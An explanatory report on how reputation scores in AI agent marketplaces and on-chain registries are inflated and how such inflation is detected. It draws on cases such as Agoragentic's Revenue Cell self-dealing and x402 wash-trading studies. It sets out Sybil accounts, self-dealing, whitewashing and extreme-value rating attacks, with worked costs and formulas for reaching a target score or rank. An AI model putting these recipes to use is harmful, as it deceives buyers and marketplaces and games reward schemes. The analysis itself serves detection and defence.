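# Reputation inflation in AI agent marketplaces and how to detect it

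## What is an agent marketplace, and what should a reputation score in one measure?

An agent marketplace is a platform or open protocol on which AI agents offer, buy and pay for services. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps. It reads a request, calls on tools or other programs, and returns a result. The customers can be people or other agents. For example, an agent that compiles a market report might hire one agent for price data and another for translation, and pay both without a person approving either purchase.

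Reputation scores exist because a buyer in such a market seldom knows the seller and often cannot judge the work before paying for it. A reputation score is a number or tier computed from an agent's recorded transactions, ratings or checks, which others use to decide whether to deal with the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, because a better and longer record brings in more and larger jobs. That also makes it worth faking, and a score can rise even if the agent has done nothing of value for anyone except its owner.

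### One job, from listing to rating

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX runs a marketplace of this kind, OKX AI. It opened the platform to developers in June 2026 after a closed trial with 50 service providers, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. In its instructions for agents, OKX (2026) defines three roles. A User Agent posts tasks and reviews the results, an Agent Service Provider (ASP) takes jobs and delivers the results, and Evaluator Agents vote when the two disagree.

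Suppose an importer needs a supplier contract translated, and someone owns an agent that translates contracts for 20 dollars. The job is invented, but the steps are the ones used on OKX's marketplace. The owner first registers an identity for the agent and lists its services and prices. One real seller reports on HackQuest, a programming-contest site, that its agent QuorixASP went live as number 4187 with five services. The importer's agent then publishes the task and negotiates with candidate sellers over an encrypted channel. It can look up their history, which the QuorixASP seller says consists of a rating, a sales count and reviews.

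Buyers pay for small automated requests one call at a time, with the payment attached to each request. For a larger job, a neutral party holds the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer accepts the work. The translator delivers the work, and the importer's agent accepts it or objects. If there is a dispute, the evaluators vote by commit-reveal, in which each posts a sealed vote and opens it later so that nobody can copy the majority. Software handles all of these exchanges, so the importer does not need to follow each step.

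The rating is the last step of the job, and it stays on the translator's record. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid in stablecoins* (2026) quotes OKX's announcement that reputation "accumulates in one place", however the work was done or paid for. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers aim to hold their value at a fixed sum, such as one dollar. A single record is convenient for buyers, but it also means that a hundred calls at one cent each count for more than one $1,000 project unless the scoring rule weights jobs by value.

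### The same job on open protocols

OKX runs its own market, although the identities in it follow a public standard. A market can also run on public standards alone, with no company in charge, and much of the available evidence about agent reputation comes from such markets. Describing them requires a few terms. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and from which nobody can delete entries. A wallet is software that holds the secret key its owner uses to sign entries. An address is the public account number belonging to that key, and one person can make as many as they like without giving a name. A gas fee is what the network charges to process an entry. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that runs automatically, by the same rules for everyone.

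Payment can go through x402, a protocol from May 2025 named after the web's old error code 402, "Payment Required". Circle's *Agent Marketplace*, a catalogue of more than 600 paid services, describes how it works. An agent calls a service without paying, and the service replies with code 402 and a price list that gives the token, network, amount and receiving address. The agent's wallet signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The service then settles the payment and returns the result. Base's *Accepting Payments*, a guide for sellers, uses a go-between called a facilitator to verify the payment, and its example price is one cent per request. Neither side needs an account. This matters for reputation because an x402 payment proves that money moved from one address to another, but not whether different parties control the two addresses.

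For work that takes longer than a web request there is ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrow. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, the series in which developers of the Ethereum blockchain propose common rules.) As Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, define it, a job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, each of them an address, and it moves through fixed states:

1. The client creates the job, which is now Open, and names the evaluator and an expiry time. Client and provider settle the price.
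2. The client pays the price into the contract. The job is Funded.
3. The provider hands in a reference to the finished work. The job is Submitted.
4. The evaluator approves, and the contract pays the provider (Completed), or the evaluator refuses, and the contract refunds the client (Rejected). If the expiry time passes first, the client can have the money back (Expired).

After a provider submits work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it, which protects the provider from a client who takes the work and withdraws the money. The standard allows the client and evaluator to be the same address, which removes this protection. The evaluator can also be a smart contract that checks a mathematical proof. Crapis and colleagues recommend that a completed job raise the provider's reputation, a rejected one lower it or leave it unchanged, and an expired one slightly lower the reputation of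 whichever side failed to act. But when a client creates a job, the contract checks only that the evaluator's address is not blank and that the expiry is in the future. These checks would not stop one person from using three addresses to fill all three roles, paying themselves and approving the result.

ERC-8004 stores agents' identities and reputations. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025 (Singh, 2026, *ERC-8004*), and it went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004's three parts in detail.

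The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the web addresses where it takes requests. A separate entry records the wallet that receives the agent's payments.

The Reputation Registry collects feedback records, each of which stores one reviewer's rating or measurement of an agent. A record holds the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a value, the position of the decimal point and up to two labels for what the value measures. A linked file can add proof of payment, which would make the feedback grounded, meaning tied to evidence that the reviewer and agent interacted. The proof is optional, and Xiong and colleagues found that few records have such backing. Reviewers can revoke their own feedback, but the revoked record stays visible on the ledger.

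The contract accepts reviews from any address except the agent owner's and those the owner has authorised to operate the agent. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) notes that the contract requires neither a deposit nor a minimum wallet age. An earlier draft, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The draft acknowledged that this would only partly prevent fake reviews. It would do little to stop owners from reviewing their own agents from a second address, because they can sign the permission too.

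The Validation Registry is for independent checks. In the earlier draft, the agent's owner asks a chosen validator to check the agent's work, for instance by running the job again, and the validator responds with a value from 0 to 100. This is potentially the best evidence of the three, but it is weakened by letting the owner choose the validator. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry on a main network by 13 May 2026, so buyers were left with the reviews.

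### From feedback records to one score

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many feedback records into one score. Someone must first decide which records to combine. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a manual for developers, lists sample entries for ERC-8004 in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of 560 dollars are both recorded as 560, distinguished only by their labels. Quicknode's public browser for the registry therefore uses only unrevoked values between 0 and 100 whose labels look like ratings, and averages them separately for each label. The registry's own summary function also requires the caller to name the reviewers whose feedback should count, according to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the manual of a programming library.

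Most of what follows uses three rules for aggregating ratings. Suppose the translator has completed 20 jobs for independent buyers, 18 rated five stars and two rated one star. SATI's manual converts each star to 20 points, so a five-star rating becomes 100 and a one-star rating becomes 20.

An average rating adds up the values and divides by their number: (18 × 100 + 2 × 20) / 20 = 92.

A tier is based on the number of completed jobs. If the thresholds were 10 jobs for bronze, 25 for silver and 100 for gold, the translator would hold bronze. Its jobs for the two unhappy customers would count as much toward that tier as its jobs for the 18 happy ones.

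The beta reputation formula sorts outcomes into good and bad and computes

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

for r good and s bad outcomes. It comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose the agent has some fixed but unknown probability of doing a job well, and that before any evidence every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, the updated belief follows what statisticians call a beta distribution, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the formula is the mean of that distribution. It equals the chance that the next job goes well, given the record. An agent without a record gets 1/2. The translator gets 19/22, or 0.864.

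Suppose the translator's owner uses a second account to buy ten more jobs from it and gives each one five stars. Suppose also that a newcomer with no real customers does the same six times.

| Record | Average rating | Tier | Beta formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, 20 real jobs | 92 | bronze | 0.864 |
| Translator, 20 real jobs and 10 bought by its owner | 94.7 | silver | 0.906 |
| Newcomer, 6 jobs bought by its owner | 100 | none | 0.875 |

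The newcomer beats the honest translator on two of the three measures. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation, meaning how good the evaluations are, from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. An average measures only level, so one fabricated review is enough for a perfect 100. A job count measures only maturity, and it takes longer to fake but ignores complaints. The beta formula combines the two and pulls short records towards one half. This adjustment helps when evidence is thin but does little against false evidence, because the derivation assumes that every outcome is an honest draw from the agent's real success rate. Six invented outcomes violate that assumption, and no term in the formula would reveal it.

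### Contribution and inflation

A score in one of these markets should measure contribution, meaning value that an independent party received and would not have had without the agent's work. The newcomer's six translations may be excellent, but they don't count as contribution because no independent party received them. An agent that quietly passes each contract to a free translation website serves real customers, who may well be pleased, but it contributes little because most of what they received came from the website.

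Reputation inflation is how far an agent's score exceeds what its contribution justifies. Under the beta formula, the translator scores 0.906, but its real jobs alone justify 0.864, so its inflation is about 0.04. The newcomer has contributed nothing, so its record justifies only the starting value of 0.5, and its inflation is 0.375. Unlike in this invented example, nobody in a live market observes contribution directly, so any figure for inflation is an estimate that depends on which records the analyst trusts.

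Scores become inflated in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

**Invented evidence** comes from jobs or reviews that never involved an independent party. Most such schemes are run by a single principal, the person or organisation that controls one or more agents or accounts. A principal who runs several accounts as if they were independent has created Sybil identities. Trading between them to create a record is self-dealing, called wash trading in finance. ERC-8004's ban on rating one's own agent does not prevent this, because it compares addresses and a principal can always use another one.

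**Real evidence can overstate an agent's work.** The customers and payments are genuine, but customers may give generous ratings out of habit or courtesy, or the agent may take credit for what another agent or the customer did. Since the buyer and seller really are different people, checking for that does not help.

A reputation score can mislead even when every review was honest and deserved, because the identity's current holder may not have earned it. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so an owner can sell a well-reviewed agent. The transfer clears the payment wallet, but the feedback stays under the agent's number, and the next customer sees the old score.

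A principal whitewashes by abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, which removes the old evidence. An agent with two good and eight bad outcomes has a beta score of 3/12, or 0.25, and registering it again raises the score to 0.5. Gatta and colleagues point out that besides paying for the new identity, the agent has to win back its customers from scratch. A whitewasher therefore has reason to fill the new record with self-dealing.

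### What software changes

Fake reviews and throwaway accounts long predate AI agents. According to Gatta and colleagues, they were held in check on conventional platforms because identities tended to last. An operator could exclude a seller, keep the transaction history and ask for a verified means of payment or business documents, so misconduct had consequences beyond a lower rating. Agent marketplaces can do some of this too. Circle, for example, reviews a service before listing it, but an open registry has no operator to do so.

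Software also makes accounts and reviews easier and cheaper to create. In OKX's instructions for agents, a chat request such as "new ASP" always means another identity, so a user can set up a second seller with one sentence. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* advertises zero gas fees on X Layer, the blockchain under its marketplace. A person who wanted fifty plausible reviews on a shopping site used to have to write them or pay someone else to do it. Now a language model can write them in seconds, and a script can submit them from fifty wallets.

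A program that reads a reputation score checks only what its author told it to check, so it can miss signs that a person might notice, such as a translator's customers all having joined on the same day. ERC-8183 allows add-on contracts, called hooks, that run before each step of a job, and Crapis and colleagues suggest using one to block any provider whose reputation falls below a threshold. With the beta formula and a threshold of 0.85, a new identity passes after five fabricated successes (6/7 = 0.857), and the forger can calculate that number beforehand.

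Automation also helps buyers. Quicknode points out that every reviewer's address has a public history, and that a wallet with six months of varied activity is a different signal from one that appeared yesterday. A buying agent could check all of a seller's reviewers this way before each purchase, which few human shoppers would have the patience to do. ERC-8004 is designed to let agents judge one another, but so far this is not common practice. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of its feedback network, found that ordinary wallets gave most of the feedback and that registered agents rarely interacted with each other, though scripts may control some of those wallets.

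## How can a seller build a record by buying from itself?

Agoragentic is a marketplace where agents call one another's services and pay for each call in the dollar stablecoin USDC. It opened on 28 February 2026. Two days later someone registered an agent named Revenue Cell 27b3, published 15 listings at the minimum price of $0.01 a call, and created 30 buyer accounts that bought only from those listings. In under four hours these accounts made 6,039 of the 6,281 calls the marketplace had on record. All other sellers together had 242.

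The buyer accounts arrived in six waves:

| First account created, 2 March | Accounts | Time between first and last | Calls made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:11 | 9 | 106 minutes | 5,016 |
| 08:27 | 2 | 7 seconds | 100 |
| 09:29 | 5 | 17 seconds | 628 |
| 10:02 | 8 | 34 seconds | 224 |
| 10:50 | 2 | about 18 minutes | 44 |
| 11:08 | 4 | 2 seconds | 40 |

Agoragentic gave sellers its "Audited" tier after 100 successful calls. Despite its name, the tier depended only on this count, and every call counted no matter who the buyer was. One buyer account, SolBuilder, made 1,150 calls in a single session, more than eleven times the number required.

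The beta formula would have done no better. About 5,987 of the calls succeeded and 52 failed, which gives a score of (5,987 + 1) / (6,039 + 2), or 0.991. The score should be only 0.5, because the record includes no independent customers.

### What the record cost

Agoragentic published the code that settles a call. It takes $0.01 from the buyer's wallet and adds $0.0095 to the seller's, and the platform keeps the remaining $0.0005. When one principal controls both wallets, the price of the call isn't a cost, because 95% of it comes back. Only the commission is lost:

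- The 100 calls needed for the "Audited" tier cost 100 × $0.0005 = $0.05.
- All 6,039 calls cost 6,039 × $0.0005 = $3.02.
- Agoragentic later confiscated the seller's $5 deposit, which brings the total to $8.02.

Agoragentic puts the operator's investment at $0.01 per call, which is twenty times the commission. That is right only if the operator never got the money back, which is possible because Agoragentic emptied the wallets of all 31 accounts when it banned the seller. It does not report how much was in them. If all the takings were still there, the operator lost about $65, including the deposit. The loss could also be below $8, since Agoragentic cancelled promotional credits in the same wallets, and such credits may have paid for some of the calls.

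The tier was cheap under any of these assumptions because it depended on the number of calls, not their price. The translator from the earlier example charges $20 a job, so at the same 5% commission its owner would pay $10 in commission for the ten fake jobs that lift it from bronze to silver. An owner who wanted only the tier would list a one-cent service and pay half a cent in commission for ten jobs.

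### Why nothing looked wrong

Each call ran as a single database transaction, in which the software debited the buyer, credited the seller and recorded the sale, or did none of these. The payment ledger therefore stayed correct. Money actually moved from one wallet to another 6,039 times, and no other user lost anything.

But the same entries fed the marketplace's popularity figures and made them useless. Agoragentic now considers only about $2 to $3 of the $63.67 in total revenue genuine, and total calls were 26 times the genuine number. A popularity figure is supposed to show how many separate parties wanted the service, but Agoragentic's ledger, like an x402 payment, could not show who controlled the wallets.

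The review of new listings could not have caught the scheme either, because the misconduct was in the purchases, which came later. Agoragentic used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to check each listing before publication, and all 15 passed. They had descriptions, prices and web addresses that returned valid responses. A limit on requests per internet address did slow the buyers down, but Agoragentic had set it to protect its servers from overload.

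The platform also had a fraud module with five detectors, but nobody had connected it to the scheduler that would run it. Staff found the operation during a routine audit, when 22 database queries showed that one seller accounted for 96% of all calls.

### How far to trust Agoragentic's account

On its *Engineering Blog*, Agoragentic presents the episode as a stress test that the marketplace survived. The company's report is the only public account, and it contains several slips. The calls in the six waves add up to 6,052, not the reported 6,039. Agoragentic writes that staff cited the inflated figures "for weeks", but the report gives the platform's status as of 12 March, twelve days after launch. The company also lists seller deposits among the improvements made after the attack, but the attacker already had a deposit to lose. These slips don't change the main finding. The evidence that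 one operator ran all 31 accounts is circumstantial but strong: accounts created seconds apart, serial names such as BuyerX1 to BuyerX8, and purchases from a single seller.

Agoragentic's claims about its remedies deserve more doubt. It says each of the five detectors would have caught Revenue Cell, but it made that judgement after it knew the answer. For the self-dealing detector, it cites the signal "same operator on both sides", which an investigator has to infer because a program can't read it from the data. For the reciprocal-loop detector, it cites an average price of $0.01 a call, which isn't evidence of loops. The account-cluster detector is more convincing, because five accounts created in 17 seconds are hard to explain innocently. But the nine accounts in the first wave made 83% of the calls, and their owner created them over 106 minutes under names such as DataForge and Portfolio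 Monitor. A rule that looks for bursts of registrations might have caught the later waves and missed most of the activity.

Agoragentic also changed the tier formula to count only successful calls. This would have made no difference, since more than 99% of Revenue Cell's calls succeeded and it had about 60 times as many successes as it needed. The company argues that its new filter, which removes banned accounts from every public figure, would have prevented the inflation "entirely". The filter uses a list of the 31 accounts, so it helps only after someone has found them.

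As a next step, Agoragentic suggests requiring several different outside buyers before a seller can rise a tier. The 30 accounts were already different buyers, but it is hard to tell whether they were outside buyers, and the proposal doesn't include a way to do so.

### Is payment volume a better signal?

A marketplace could respond by counting money instead of calls. On Agoragentic this would help a little, because the commission grows with the price and faking $1,000 of revenue would cost $50. The x402 protocol takes no commission, and the facilitator that posts the payment to the blockchain usually covers the network fee. An owner can therefore usually send the same $1,000 between their own wallets repeatedly without losing any of it.

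*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this happens. It covers every x402 payment on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. The researchers counted a payment only if it left the ledger entry typical of x402 and came through one of 30 known facilitators.

Many of the usual signs of wash trading don't distinguish fake trade from real here, because honest agents also buy around the clock, at high speed and at identical tiny prices. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone else. They grouped wallets into clusters if the same unusual source had funded them or if their addresses shared a deliberately chosen ending, then sorted the payments into three classes. A payment is *fictitious* if the payer and the recipient are the same address,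 or if it belongs to a cluster that no money ever leaves. It is *internal* if both wallets belong to one cluster but some money leaves that cluster. All other payments are *unattributed*, which means only that the method found no link between the two sides.

| Class | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% |

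The value of payments is no more reliable than their number as a measure of genuine activity. The provably fictitious share is far larger by value than by number of payments. Adding the internal payments brings the share that stayed inside one wallet or cluster to 71% of the money and 85% of the payments. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports estimates by the data firm Artemis that linked about 48% of x402 transactions up to December 2025, and 81% of the volume, to artificial activity.

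Much of the fictitious value came from the simplest method, in which a wallet pays itself. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times over about two weeks, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. A marketplace could remove such payments by checking whether the sender and recipient addresses are identical. That check would miss the four closed clusters, but they moved only $0.78 million.

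The internal class is harder to interpret. In its largest cluster, someone split $10,000 among 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to one address, which a service called lnpay advertises as its own. The address received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the original funder. The net cost was $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment, less than half of what Revenue Cell's operator paid in commission.

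Ling and colleagues don't call this wash trading. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents would also fund them from a single account, and transfers on its own books could be payments for real work. Such payments still aren't evidence of independent customers. The fictitious class is also so strict that it would have excluded Revenue Cell, whose commission went to an outside party. Even with the benefit of the doubt for every cluster that rests on a single piece of evidence, the fictitious and internal classes together make up 72% of payments.

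The genuine market on Base over those nine months was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue, and the upper figure is all the money that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious. The range is wide because a blockchain does not record whether anyone received a service.

### Simpler filters, and what gets through them

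Other analysts have used rules that are easier to apply. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half the original value. The ten-buyer rule must also remove some honest small sellers, and it would not have removed Revenue Cell, which had 30 buyers.

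x402station (2026), a monitoring service, flags a service if it reports at least 1,000 calls in 30 days from no more than two payers, if it averages 20,000 or more calls per payer, or if it records payments while its web address gives no valid x402 response. In July 2026 this rule flagged 19 services with 13.4% of all reported calls. Revenue Cell averaged about 400 calls per listing and 200 per buyer, so it would have stayed well below both numerical limits. x402station says openly that it cannot see links between wallets and that its flags are not proof of wash trading.

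Artemis uses a more elaborate rule but keeps it secret so that projects cannot evade it. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, Artemis classed an average of 63.94% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, with a peak of 90.21% on one day. Because the rule is secret, nobody outside Artemis can check how many honest sellers had transactions classed this way.

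Some activity is hard to classify even when all the data is visible. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) examined small automated payments on five blockchains and found that two patterns made up 83% of them. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others.

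Bitquery does not allege wash trading in either case. The buyer on Base paid 183,820 different prices, which would fit a real service that charges by use. The seller had sent out only six transactions, so there was no sign of the money returning to the buyer. But a principal who owns both wallets does not need to return it. If the two wallets also had unrelated sources of funds, Ling and colleagues' method would leave their payments unattributed.

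### When revenue decides rank and reward

An operator has a reason to buy from itself when a public ranking is based on transactions or revenue. Ling and colleagues note that x402scan, a public index, ranks services by completed transactions. They also found that, among the 234 sellers in the catalogue that had earned at least $10 through x402, the largest earners were the receiving addresses of fictitious or internal clusters. A buyer who sorted the catalogue by revenue would have seen them first.

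Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, calculated what it would cost to reach the top of such a ranking. They took 90 days of real x402 payments and 813 buyers who afterwards tried a new seller. Into this record they inserted an invented seller and computed the cheapest set of extra payments that would bring it to a given rank for all 813, at a network fee of $0.017 per payment. Two of the rankings they tested behave very differently:

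- **Usage.** First place costs $217,539, because overtaking the busiest seller takes 12.8 million payments. A place in the top 25 costs only $310.
- **Spending by similar customers.** This ranking adds up what a seller has received from buyers who share at least one supplier with the person asking. First place costs about two cents.

The second ranking fails because it depends on payment amounts. The attacker creates one account, makes a tiny purchase from a supplier that the target also uses, and then pays a very large sum to its own seller. The attacker keeps the money and loses only the network fees, so the payment can be as large as the ranking requires.

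First place by usage could cost far less to buy than the high price suggests. *Anduin* defines usage as the number of different buyers, but a cost of 12.8 million fees fits only a count of payments. The record contained 136,646 buyers, so even a seller who had served all of them could be overtaken with 136,647 new accounts, for about $2,323. The fee is also an average across blockchains. Ling and colleagues estimate a fee of about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the facilitators paid it. The largest sustained fall in the number of payments came after the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, although some of the big clusters were winding down in the same weeks.

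Rewards tied to revenue can make buying from oneself profitable, even apart from the reputation it builds. Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which agents hire one another, began offering such rewards in February 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), the scheme pays out up to $1 million a month, with larger shares for agents that complete more jobs, receive higher ratings and earn more revenue. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI* (2026) reports that the first round paid half a million dollars on just over $1 million of revenue, or roughly 50 cents per dollar.

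If rewards depended only on revenue and the platform took a 5% commission, as Agoragentic does, an owner who bought $1,000 of services from its own agent would lose $50 to the commission and collect about $500 in rewards. Self-dealing is profitable whenever the reward per dollar of revenue exceeds the commission. The second round paid about $200,000 on $2.8 million, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026). At that rate, about 7 cents per dollar, the owner would still come out about $21 ahead.

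Some participants tried to manipulate the first round, and Virtuals responded with an "Agent Score" meant to exclude them. For the third round, it planned to favour revenue from a diverse set of buyers and restrict concentrated spending. It is unknown how much of the revenue came from self-dealing. RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings* (2026) counted 3.23 million jobs created on the platform up to March 2026, whether or not they were completed, and found that a single address was the provider in more than 1.38 million of them. RNWY suspects that the address belongs to a popular utility agent.

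Favoring sellers with diverse buyers would make the simplest form of self-dealing, with one buying wallet and one selling wallet, less rewarding. But it would also give self-dealers a reason to spread the same spending over more accounts, and Revenue Cell's operator could create four accounts in two seconds.

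## How much of the feedback in an open agent registry is fabricated?

Revenue Cell's operator had to pay for every entry in its record, even if most of the money came back. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry lets owners skip the purchase and rate their own agent from a second wallet for a small network fee. To measure how people have used the registry, Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and feedback records on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (another blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts) from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the files these entries link to and looked for x402 payments by the reviewers on Base.

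| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

About 92% of these feedback records came from reviewers whom the study flagged as likely Sybil identities. This is the closest thing to an overall estimate of fabricated feedback, but it is based on where the reviewers' money came from, and nobody has proved that each record is fabricated. Almost four fifths of the records are from Base, so the percentage mostly reflects feedback there.

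### Many rated agents offer no service

On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents had no link to a file describing them, as did 37% on Base. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but few of those files declared a service. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is used for 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain. The study's abstract calls the declared services "live", but its classification required only that an agent's file list a service. The shares in the table may therefore overstate how many agents a buyer could use.

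*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, all within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026. They belonged to 394 wallets, and ten of those wallets held just over half. Of the agents, 2,144 had a link to a file, and only 72 of those links led to a file Liu could read.

Registering agents in bulk isn't deceptive in itself. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, which looks like a company giving identities to its users. People can also reserve an identity before building the agent.

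The large number of ratings on empty entries is harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file, and only 4,495 had a valid file with a service. Some reviewers may have known an agent from another platform. But if customers were rating sellers they had used, rated agents without any description should not outnumber those with a declared service by more than two to one.

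### What the ratings measure

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it in a market where others have reason to cheat:

1. All ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale (*commensurability*).
2. A few dishonest ratings cannot move the average as far as the attacker likes, and each identity has limited influence (*robustness*).
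3. Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify (*groundedness*).
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation can bring in (*economic soundness*).

The registry met none of them. Scores are not commensurable even without an attacker, because the standard lets developers choose what a number means. On Ethereum, 19 records carry the label "review". Their median score is 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so some reviewers evidently scored out of five and others out of 100. An agent rated five out of five by one reviewer and 86 out of 100 by another would average 45.5.

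Other labels work more like on/off flags. On Base, all 2,946 records labelled "trade" have the value 0, and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" have the value 1. Either would look like a terrible review if it were averaged with ratings out of 100. Revenue entries, which average about 1,640, would raise the score instead. The translator in the earlier example has 20 ratings that average 92. Adding one revenue entry of 1,640 would raise its average to (20 × 92 + 1,640) / 21, or about 166, without anyone meaning to deceive.

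Values outside 0 to 100 are rare. Xiong and colleagues count 764 above 100 and 20 below zero on Base, well under 1% of the records there. Another passage of the paper reports only three such values, but its breakdown by label, with 730 revenue entries above 100, supports the larger count. Dropping these values would not fix the more common problem that incompatible scales also overlap between 0 and 100.

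An agent's scores on different chains also show no clear relationship. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Among 28 agents with feedback on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. In the larger group, nearly all the BNB Smart Chain scores were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, a buyer who saw only those scores would think almost every agent was excellent, while the same agents' scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

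### How many ratings it takes to move an average

The registry's summary function returns the mean of the selected ratings, and the contract accepts values from -10^38 to 10^38. One rating can therefore move an average to any realistic target.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m. They add up to nm, so one more rating v changes the mean to (nm + v) / (n + 1). If the attacker wants this to equal a target t, solving for v gives

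v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The translator's 20 ratings add up to 1,840. Its owner can raise the mean from 92 to 95 by posting a single rating of 155 (21 × 95 − 1,840). A rival can instead lower the mean to 50 by posting a rating of −790 (21 × 50 − 1,840).

A long history of honest ratings gives an agent almost no protection, because the attacker only has to choose a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

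Software that reads the registry can stop this attack by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100, as Quicknode's public browser does, and one modified version of the contracts forces every value into that range. The attacker then has to post several ordinary top ratings. If V is the highest value allowed, k top ratings change the mean to (nm + kV) / (n + k). For this to reach t, the sum nm + kV must be at least t(n + k), which rearranges to k(V − t) ≥ n(t − m). The attacker therefore needs

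k = n(t − m) / (V − t), rounded up,

for any target between the present mean and the maximum.

If ratings are capped at 100, raising the translator from 92 to 95 takes 20 × 3 / 5 = 12 ratings of 100 instead of one rating of 155. Raising it to 98 takes 20 × 6 / 2 = 60, because a rating of 100 has less effect on an average that is already close to 100. A lower limit also makes it harder to damage a competitor. If the lowest rating is zero, the same algebra gives n(m − t) / t, so lowering the translator to 50 takes 20 × 42 / 50 = 16.8, or 17 ratings of zero.

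These numbers grow in proportion to n, so a cap protects an agent only if it already has many ratings. To reach a target of 90, an agent with a mean of 80 needs as many false top ratings as it has real ratings. Its owner must write twenty if it has twenty real ratings, but only one if it has one, since (80 + 100) / 2 = 90. One top rating is enough whenever the mean is at least 90 − 10/n, which is 80 for an agent with one rating, 85 with two and 88 with five.

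Most agents in the registry have very few ratings. On Ethereum, rated agents had two records each on average. A later forum analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that 1,473 of the 1,652 Ethereum agents with any reviewer up to 9 June 2026 had exactly one. The higher average on BNB Smart Chain, 6.8 records per rated agent, is mostly due to a single group of connected wallets, which wrote 21,863 of the chain's 29,444 records about 312 agents. The other 3,998 rated agents had fewer than two records each on average.

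Xiong and colleagues applied the capped formula to labels that appear to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each chain, the median agent needed only one additional top rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Five were also enough for more than 60% of agents to reach 95. A cap makes little practical difference for these agents, because an attacker can still reach the target with a few ratings.

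### Hardly any feedback comes with proof of a transaction

The share of feedback records that contain neither proof of payment nor a reference to the task is 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Ethereum has two payment proofs, Base has 770, and BNB Smart Chain has none.

A review without a proof may still be genuine, because the field is optional and an honest customer may not bother to fill it in. Xiong and colleagues therefore also searched the payment records to see whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent a USDC payment, to any recipient, in the form that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

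A reviewer passes this test after paying any agent, even if the review is about a different one, so at most about 5% of the feedback on Base could be supported by the reviewer's own x402 payments. The other 95% is not necessarily fabricated, because the test can miss real customers who used a free service, paid by another method or reviewed from a different wallet.

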